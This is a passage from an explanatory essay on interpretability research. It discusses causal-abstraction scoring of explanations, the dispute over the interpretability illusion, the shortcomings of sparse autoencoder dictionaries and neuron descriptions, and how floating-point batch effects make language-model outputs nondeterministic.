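The second path never carries a value of 6 when the inputs only go up to 4, but the leak is visible even with ordinary values if we measure the total before rounding. In the same run, changing a from 0 to 4 on the second path moves the total from 7.0 to 7.4. The equivalent for a language model is to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the most likely one.

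### Which measures detect a wrong explanation?

IIA is one of many ways to score an explanation. To compare them, Méloux and colleagues collected ten simulated systems whose correct coarse descriptions are known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, two models of heat flow, a gene network, and the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. For each system, the researchers also made wrong explanations by altering the detailed model, the coarse model or the map.

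They then tested more than thirty metrics. Some only check whether the two models give similar outputs. Others compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, or measure what information the internal states contain. The causal metrics intervene on internal variables. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good metric should give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a wrong one an error of at least 0.15. Metrics based on causal abstraction were the best at separating correct explanations from wrong ones, and they worked on the widest range of systems.

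Méloux and colleagues also built six small experiments in which a wrong explanation matches the system's ordinary behaviour. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, which gives the same z for every x. In another, x determines m and m determines y, but y also switches on whenever two other variables, a and b, differ. The wrong explanation leaves out a and b, which never differ unless something disturbs them.

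None of the non-causal metrics reliably detected these errors, and IIA detected only two of the six. IIA missed the wrong formula for m because it checks only the final output. Metrics that checked intermediate variables detected that error, but they missed the hidden link from a and b because they didn't intervene on the omitted variables. They also missed an unmapped food supply that affected the number of prey. Only the researchers' metric, which includes interventions on omitted variables, detected all six errors.

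### The Causal Abstraction Error

This metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), is the average violation of the consistency condition:

CAE = average of D(E(Y | do(ν)), τ(M(Y | u, do(μ)))).

Y is the set of coarse variables that the researcher checks, which can include intermediate ones. D measures how far apart the two results are, and u is the random input to the detailed system. In one version of the method, each trial has five steps:

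1. Choose one or more coarse variables at random and give them random values. This is ν.
2. Choose a random detailed state that has those coarse values. This is μ.
3. In some trials, also add random noise to the unmapped variables.
4. Run both models and summarise the detailed result with τ.
5. Record the difference D.

Step 2 can detect a leak within the variables that the explanation includes, because it tests different detailed states that have the same coarse value. Step 3 tests for leaks from the variables that the explanation omits. The other version of CAE starts with a random detailed intervention and derives the matching coarse one.

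CAE depends on how often each kind of trial occurs. For the three-number network with inputs from 0 to 4, let D be the size of the error in the output. If half the trials change the term on the second path to 0.6, the output is off by one in those trials and CAE is 0.5. If no trial changes it, CAE is zero.

About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect a wrong explanation, but rarer errors take more. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of the sampled interventions, finding a failure takes roughly 1/p interventions, however large the network is. An error that appears in one intervention in a million takes about three million interventions to find with 95% probability.

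The evidence for testing omitted variables is narrow. Only two of the ten systems, the gene network and a logic circuit, have any unmapped variables, so the extra test does nothing in the other eight. Most of the support comes from the two small experiments in which Méloux and colleagues deliberately placed errors in omitted variables. These experiments prove that other metrics can miss such errors, but they don't show how common the errors are in trained networks. The benchmark's only transformer wasn't trained, since a compiler wrote its weights from a program for ranking numbers.

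### When any algorithm fits any network

CAE and IIA both evaluate a coarse model under a particular map, and choosing another map can make a leak disappear. In the three-number network, suppose the researcher defines the stored variable as T = 1.1a + b, which describes the network better than a + b. The output is then round(T + c), so a makes no further difference once we know T.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if there is no limit on this freedom. Their argument has four steps:

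1. An algorithm explains a network if there is *some* map under which interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm.
2. The map may first recode the activations in each layer, as DAS does with a rotation. The definition requires the recoding to be reversible, but doesn't limit how complicated it can be.
3. If the network meets certain conditions, then for any algorithm that performs the same task, there is a recoding that makes every interchange intervention match.
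4. Every such algorithm therefore counts as an explanation of the network, so finding a match doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

Step 3 is a theorem, and it relies on five assumptions:

- **The possible inputs can be listed.** This is true of text and digital images, even if the list is infinite.
- **Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, if its activations are exact real numbers.
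- **Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.** This can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice for language models.
- **The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.** Large networks should meet this condition for most reasonable algorithms.
- **The network performs the task correctly.**

The second and third assumptions help explain why the theorem holds. Because each input produces distinct activations, a complex enough recoding can identify the base and source inputs from those activations. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and set the activations so that the later layers produce that output. The recoding therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

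Some networks store some information non-linearly, so a researcher who allows only rotations might miss real structure. But if the researcher allows every possible recoding, the test can't rule out any algorithm that performs the task.

### How far this happens in practice

The theorem only proves that a suitable recoding exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They compared three options: no recoding, a rotation, and a flexible non-linear recoding by a second neural network.

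They tested a small network that was over 99% accurate on a version of the task with two pairs. With rotations, IIA for the natural program fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the program's variables are only in the earlier layers. With the non-linear recoding, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most flexible recoding, IIA was over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

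Their other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear recoding, IIA was 100% for models of every size even before training.

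Two results limit how far the theorem applies in practice. An algorithm that stores the first of the four objects stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of recoding, probably because the second network wasn't powerful enough. In the name task, a recoding trained on one set of names worked poorly on sentences with new names. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order.

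Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation of this kind should be central to judging an explanation. An ordinary test set isn't enough, because their recodings of untrained models also worked on new examples with familiar names. Comparing with an untrained network also helps, since a high score there must come from the recoding. Rotations do better on this comparison, and in the 410-million-parameter model their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even rotations may add some information.

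### Should an unrestricted match count as an explanation?

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of this argument, but are less troubled by it.

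One of their replies is that even a strange map can be useful, because a researcher can use it to change the network's behaviour through familiar concepts such as "same shape", and to change one variable without disturbing the others. If an explanation only has to cover one precisely defined task, they see little reason to demand more. They are therefore inclined to accept that a network with such a match really implements the algorithm.

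I think this makes the word "implement" mean too little. A researcher may be able to control the network using a map that computes the answer itself, but that doesn't show how the network normally reaches its answer, any more than replacing the network's output directly would.

Their stronger reply is that people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't observed. To do this, the map has to use variables natural to the network, so that a new pair of symbols automatically produces the right value of "same" or "different". Rotations might meet this condition more often than arbitrary recodings, because later layers can easily read information from a direction. Researchers can test this by measuring how well a map predicts the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. But they would then be choosing between maps by how well they predict, rather than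 by causal abstraction alone.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE doesn't solve the problem either. A sufficiently contrived map could still pass, even though their maps can't assign the same detailed variable to two coarse variables and the test of omitted variables makes it harder to hide influences outside the explanation.

### The dispute over subspaces

Limiting the map to rotations doesn't remove every difficulty. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activity along a single direction can change the output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Let A be the source, B the base, and v a direction of length 1. The swap changes the base's activations to

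act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the two activation vectors.

They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is *disconnected*, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third neuron passes x to the output.

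One direction points equally along the first and second neurons. If we swap its value from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron supplied the difference between the runs, and the swap passed part of it to the second neuron, which is never active in an ordinary run. The swap therefore only seems to show that this direction stores the input.

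Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used DAS to look for a direction that stores which name comes first. They measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A 100% reduction means the gap disappeared.

| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
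|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half the gap. Most of this effect vanished when the direction's disconnected part was removed, even though that part shouldn't matter if the direction were part of the normal mechanism. MLP layers have many disconnected dimensions, which make such effects possible. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under the same test, and Makelov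 and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argue that good directions fail the test. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction has a disconnected part too, because raising that neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that without this part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

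I think this calculation is mistaken, because it leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1, and the formula for a swap requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the output is 5, so the good direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, so the test can't distinguish between them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles. The test is more informative in GPT-2, because many different directions can affect the MLP layer's output.

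Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more persuasive. In the MLP layer, DAS switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable. They also point out that a large reduction in the gap can mean little. For example, lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the gap. But in GPT-2 the right name is typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so removing 46.7% of that gap cuts the ratio to roughly 6.5, which is a real effect even though the answer usually stays the same.

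They also object to another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, which trained a direction on a single pair of facts. A swap between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a sentence about another landmark can succeed just by forcing one particular answer. Evidence for a general variable would require training the direction on many facts and testing it on others.

The two groups largely agree about what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They disagree about whether an effect that appears only after a swap is evidence about the network's own algorithm. I think Makelov and colleagues are right to discount such an effect when predicting ordinary behaviour, because the dormant path contributes almost nothing until a researcher activates it.

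### Activations that no input produces

The swap in the three-neuron network sets the second neuron to 2, although it is zero on every input. Even a simple swap can combine values that each occur normally but never occur together. In the three-number network with inputs up to 4, S can be 8 only if a is 4, so copying S = 8 into a run where a = 0 creates such a combination.

Excluding all such states would make the tests less sensitive. One of Méloux and colleagues' experiments has an intermediate variable with four possible values, 0 to 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. Two explanations differ on what happens at 1, which doesn't matter for ordinary inputs but could if a new kind of input produced a 1. But adding noise to omitted variables in this experiment sometimes pushed the system into unusual states and raised the error of the correct explanation. A test that allows every possible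 state can therefore show leaks that would never occur in use.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes making unusual combinations less likely by dividing activations into subspaces with as little mutual information as possible, so that the value in one is a poor predictor of the value in another. A researcher can then combine one subspace from one run with the rest from another and usually get a combination that could have occurred naturally. The disconnected and dormant directions in Makelov and colleagues' illusion come from a division whose parts have very high mutual information, so the method should avoid that division. The experiments also make swaps in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise.

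This approach is limited because many real features aren't independent. A feature for the word "keys" and a feature for "plural subject" usually occur together, so a method for finding independent subspaces will tend to put them in the same one. Swapping that subspace would keep the two features in a natural combination, but it wouldn't show which of them determined the verb.

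## What a list of features leaves out

Researchers have to find a coarse variable before they can swap it between two runs. In large language models, they often get one from a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a short list of dictionary entries and their strengths. If the list were complete, nothing else in the vector would affect the network's output once the list was fixed. Real lists are incomplete, and it is often hard to tell whether the network or the autoencoder is the cause.

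### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a later neuron detects feature A by firing whenever the activation vector extends more than 1 unit along A's direction. Three other features each have a cosine of 0.1 with A, so one unit of any of them adds 0.1 along A. If A is absent and only one of the three is active, at strength 5, it adds 0.5, which is too little to make the neuron fire. If all three are active at strength 5, they add 1.5, and the neuron fires even though A is absent.

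Testing the neighbours one at a time or in pairs wouldn't reveal this, since a pair adds exactly 1. If each neighbour is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active together on one input in a million. In a new kind of document where each is active half the time, all three are active together on one input in eight, although the weights haven't changed.

A higher threshold would cause a different error. At a threshold of 2, the three neighbours would no longer trigger the neuron, but neither would a genuine A of strength 1.5. Overlaps can also be negative, and three neighbours with a cosine of −0.1 would reduce a genuine A from 2 to 0.5.

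If these four features are the only ones involved, and no direction is a mixture of the other three, then only one set of strengths produces this vector, namely 5 for each neighbour and 0 for A. An algorithm that solved for all four strengths together would correctly list A as absent. But the neuron only measures how far the vector extends along A, so it would fire anyway. Someone who used the list to predict whether the neuron fires would therefore be wrong, even though the list is accurate.

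A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't interfere in this way. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. With two neurons, for example, one feature could point along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet neither feature adds anything along the other's direction.

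Overlaps also create misleading connections between features. The *virtual weight* between two features is the effect that one has on the other through the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have some useless or harmful virtual weights, because so many features share so few dimensions. They call these *interference weights*. A large interference weight can connect two features that never occur together, suggesting a mechanism that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

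Anthropic's researchers had already found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. An explanation of how the model processes ordinary text can leave these weights out, but the model could still use them on an unusual input. To study such weights more closely, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps or hurts.

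### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Even a good dictionary doesn't reproduce the activation vector exactly. If x is the original vector and Sae(x) is the reconstruction, the remainder is x − Sae(x). Researchers measure the effect of omitting it by replacing x with Sae(x) and recording how much the model's loss rises, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4.

Researchers often report the share of the loss that a dictionary "recovers", compared with deleting the layer's activations. This can make a dictionary look better than it is. For example, the loss might be 2.5 normally, 2.8 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 10 when the activations are deleted. The dictionary then recovers 7.2 of the 7.5 points, or 96%. But if the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than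 it did with the original activations.

The remainder might be random noise, or it might consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the remainder from the original activation vector, then tested it on activations not used for fitting. In their summary, the formula predicts about half of the remainder vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). Results for individual dictionaries ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm.

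Noise wouldn't be this predictable, so Engels and colleagues infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. They also ruled out the possibility that the formula was only lengthening the reconstructions, which were about 10% too short. Its predictions pointed in a clearly different direction from the original vector.

Larger dictionaries did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The average rise in loss therefore hides the fact that the list of features is consistently worse for some passages than others.

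The part of the remainder that the linear formula couldn't predict was harder to reduce. In the middle layers, this nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. In some other layers it shrank a little. If the middle-layer trend continued, no dictionary of this kind, however large, would remove the nonlinear part.

Engels and colleagues suspected that the nonlinear part wasn't made of ordinary features that the dictionary hadn't learned yet. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with their suspicion but too small to confirm it.

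Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part therefore matters, but nobody has a good description of it.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but chose the active entries with a slower, better algorithm, similar to the one that solved for all the strengths together in the example of feature A. This reduced the unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so most of that part evidently doesn't come from the faster algorithm's choice of entries.

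Some of the rise in loss might come from the network's sensitivity to changes in its activations, rather than from information the dictionary leaves out. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that reconstructions harmed performance more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers made the comparison fairer by replacing the random changes with changes in the direction from one real activation vector to another, and the difference disappeared.

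### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), show the remainder explicitly. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. They train a dictionary whose features imitate the outputs of all the MLP layers.
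2. For each layer and token in the prompt, they subtract the imitation from the real output and store the difference as an *error node*.
3. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the values from that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each feature and error node contributes to later features and to the answer.

With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. But the match is weak evidence that the explanation is good, because the researchers copied each error node from the model's own run. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so if half of the influence on an answer comes from them, the graph doesn't show where that half came from.

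The researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest dictionary and left out the error nodes. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Error nodes also limit what a graph can predict about interventions. If a researcher turns down an early feature, the remainder in later layers will usually change too, but the graph has no arrow for that change and keeps the old error, which was correct only for the original run. Features from earlier parts of the network could supply some of the missing arrows, though Engels and colleagues found that such features predicted at most about 10% of the remainder in the layer they tested.

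### Splitting one feature into many

A small dictionary might have a single entry for programming, while a larger one has separate entries for Python and JavaScript. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also learn features missing from smaller ones, so the number of entries doesn't measure how many features a network has.

The reward for using few entries per text encourages splitting features into more specific ones. Suppose a network represents the language and topic of a text separately, and there are 5 languages and 20 topics. A dictionary could have 25 entries and use two for each text. It could also have 100 entries, such as "French cooking" and "Polish football", and use one. The larger dictionary is sparser and reconstructs the vectors equally well. But none of its entries means just "French", so a researcher who wanted to switch off French would have to find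 20 entries.

At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every passage in its training data. Each passage would then need only one active entry and leave no remainder, but the dictionary would explain nothing about what the passages have in common.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word. A dictionary may have a feature that seems to fire on every word beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short", because a more specific feature fires instead and also encodes the first letter.

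Sparsity explains this too. Suppose the network represents "short" by adding a direction for S to a direction for the word itself. Listing the two directions separately takes two entries. But training can change the "short" entry to include the S direction, so that this one entry produces the same vector. The list is then shorter, and the reconstruction is just as good.

Absorption can therefore happen without leaving a remainder or raising the loss. If 30% of the S words in a text are absorbed, the S entry fires on only the other 70%, even though the network represents the first letter every time. A researcher who switched off the S entry would see no effect on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter there. A classifier built on the S entry would miss the same words, and could miss a larger share of S words on new inputs where absorbed words are more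 common.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of dictionaries for real language models and found absorption. They concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity isn't enough to fix it. The problem in these cases is the dictionary, because the information is still in the activations, where a simple classifier trained on labelled words can detect it.

Researchers sometimes make features coarser on purpose. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one turn, the assistant wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

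A language model then tried to pick the right turn out of ten using each kind of feature. It succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features but only 74% of the time with the averaged ones. When it had to choose which kind described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. The averaged features lose exact words and phrases, which matter for identifying a turn but much less for deciding whether the assistant made a mistake.

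### Neurons for weekdays and for Tuesday

Splitting might also reflect something real in the network. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of MLP neurons that are active together. They put the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z defines a feature as a weighted group of neurons, usually limited to 1% of the layer's neurons. Y gives the non-negative strength of each feature on each token. The researchers then applied the same method to the groups, using fewer groups each time, so that specific features merged into general ones.

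In GPT-2 models, the features for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that", and recorded the change in the score of each day's name:

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
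| Monday's own | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | +2.6 |

The core behaves like a coarse feature for "day of the week", and the other neurons mostly determine which day. This is evidence that the network itself has both levels, so at least some splitting isn't just a side effect of training a dictionary.

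The two levels aren't fully separate, though, because a day's own neurons also affect how likely the model is to name any day. Suppose all seven days start out equally likely and the scores of other words don't change. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons then reduces the total weight on the seven days by about 70%, because the other six days lose much more than Tuesday gains. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raises the total by about 46%. Someone who knew only how active the core was would therefore mispredict whether the model names a day at all.

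Shafran and colleagues also tested whether general features usually have the same effects as the specific ones beneath them. For each specific feature, they listed the ten tokens whose scores it raised most, then measured what share of those were also among the 50 tokens that the general feature above it raised most. The average share was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen features.

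Parent and child features are clearly related, but Shafran and colleagues go too far in concluding that parents consistently cover their children's effects. On this measure, the parents miss more than half of those effects. The test itself could account for part of the shortfall. The children's lists hardly overlapped, so a parent with ten children would have about 100 tokens to cover and only 50 places in its own list, which caps its score at about 50%.

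### Does the leak come from the network or the tool?

Researchers can avoid reconstruction errors by describing the network in terms of neurons instead. Neurons are part of the network, so a full list of their activations exactly determines the output of each MLP layer. They moved to dictionaries because they thought a list of neurons would be too long and too hard to interpret.

Arora and colleagues tested the first concern on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a task, on *faithfulness* and *completeness*. They measured faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average activation and checking how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They measured completeness by setting the circuit itself to its average activation and checking how much preference remained, which should be close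 to zero. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both.

Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because researchers compared them with the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap between neurons and dictionaries.

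The dictionary circuits also had an advantage because they could include the error term as a component. When a circuit relies on an error term, part of its measured performance comes from a whole vector that nobody has explained.

Arora and colleagues set all but 200 neurons to their averages, which showed that the model can do without the other neurons' variation on these sentences. This doesn't test what happens when those neurons take unusual values, as Méloux and colleagues' test of omitted variables would, so it doesn't show that the 200 neurons screen off the rest of the network. A list of 200 neurons also doesn't fully describe how they interact. When Arora and colleagues kept only the most important connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to get faithfulness above 80%.

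A second example shows how much a readable explanation can omit. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that influenced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. The model therefore seems to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but this explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons.

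A network might have few enough neurons to list, but the neurons could still be too confusing to interpret. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, and bases this partly on the image model InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and researchers thought that later layers recovered the car from them. Cammarata re-examined the model and found that nothing in the later layers did this. After changes to the architecture that also help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, even though the size and training data stayed the same.

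Cammarata also trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds. If language models do the same, some of the feature splitting in dictionaries could mirror how neurons become more specific in larger networks.

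A single label fits weak activations less well. One neuron in a language model responds strongly to the *Titanic* and faintly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts this as one function with related responses. But the label "Titanic" would be wrong for many of the neuron's weaker responses, and Cammarata's figure of about 90% of poles with one main function depends on how many of those responses count.

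Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons that still have recognizable meanings.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues report that these form a small part of the model's activity, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron could therefore contribute one concept that the J-lens detects and something less verbal that it misses,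 so Shone and Dunlap may have underestimated how often neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

Using neurons also doesn't get rid of the remainder, because people still have to describe what each neuron does. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a language model, which could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. The other 27% is detail that the description leaves out, and errors that look small for one neuron could add up in a proof about the whole network.

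Neurons don't always do better than other directions, either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this fits Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy, but it also shows that a network's neurons won't always be clear.

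The evidence suggests that both the dictionary and the network contribute to these gaps. Absorption and part of the remainder come from the way researchers train dictionaries. Interference comes from the network, since it would persist even with perfect features. The cause of the nonlinear remainder is still unclear. Researchers can't settle the question with the usual summary scores, because a dictionary can score well without capturing what the network learned. Comparison with an untrained network can help reveal when this happens, as it can for the maps in causal abstraction.

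### Are features the right units?

The search for a complete list of features rests on an assumption often called the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, that each feature is a direction, and that each has a meaning a person could understand. The weak version holds only that networks represent some things as directions. It has a lot of support, because researchers have found many directions that change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. Even thousands of such examples wouldn't prove the strong version, which is a claim about everything the network computes.

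Some features don't fit a list of separate directions. Shafran and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary with one entry for each day could reproduce all seven points exactly, but it would omit the order of the days. If later layers worked out "three days after Monday" by rotating the point about 154 degrees around the circle, a researcher with only the seven entries couldn't see that rotation.

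Features also don't have to add up to the activation vector. A network might store a temperature as a single number, and later neurons might compute whether it is above 0 or above 30. Both are useful features, but the vector isn't the sum of an "above 0" part and an "above 30" part, so an autoencoder that splits it into such parts will describe it badly.

A more basic objection is that a list of features can leave out how the network computes them. Suppose a dictionary has a feature that fires on French text. The network might recognise French by its accents or by its grammar, and on ordinary text the feature would look the same either way. On French typed without accents, it would fail if the network relied on accents and work if it relied on grammar. To predict which would happen, a researcher has to know how the network computes the feature as well as what the feature means.

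Some of a model's knowledge may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code contained such a rule. The tendency came from how its other rules worked together. If a language model has knowledge of this kind, a larger dictionary of features won't include it, and the omission won't show up as reconstruction error.

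Defenders of features can drop the requirement that people understand each one. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter is a valid variable even though it doesn't correspond to anything in the input. A network could have many features like this. This change makes their hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because almost any structure could count as a feature that nobody understands yet.

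Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could predict a vector's squared length, as it should if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. The formula was almost perfect for the original activations, as the hypothesis implies. It was notably worse for the nonlinear remainder, so the remainder probably isn't a simple sum of features that the dictionary has yet to learn.

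## Small details of input and arithmetic that change a model's output

A network's output can depend on details outside the network, such as how a chip adds numbers, how someone punctuates a question, or which digits appear in the training data. People describe these conditions in coarse terms, such as "the same question", and expect the same result whenever the description fits.

### Why the order of addition matters

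Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Each number in a network layer's output is typically a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel, and the best way to divide the sums among them depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition. The user can't control this, because the batch size depends on how many other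 people are using the service.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that results can vary with the order in which parallel threads run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and shows that it is incomplete. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. Users get different answers mainly because the batch size varies.

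### From a rounding error to a different answer

At a setting called temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. From then on, the two runs were continuing different texts, and a long chain of reasoning can reach a different conclusion as a result.

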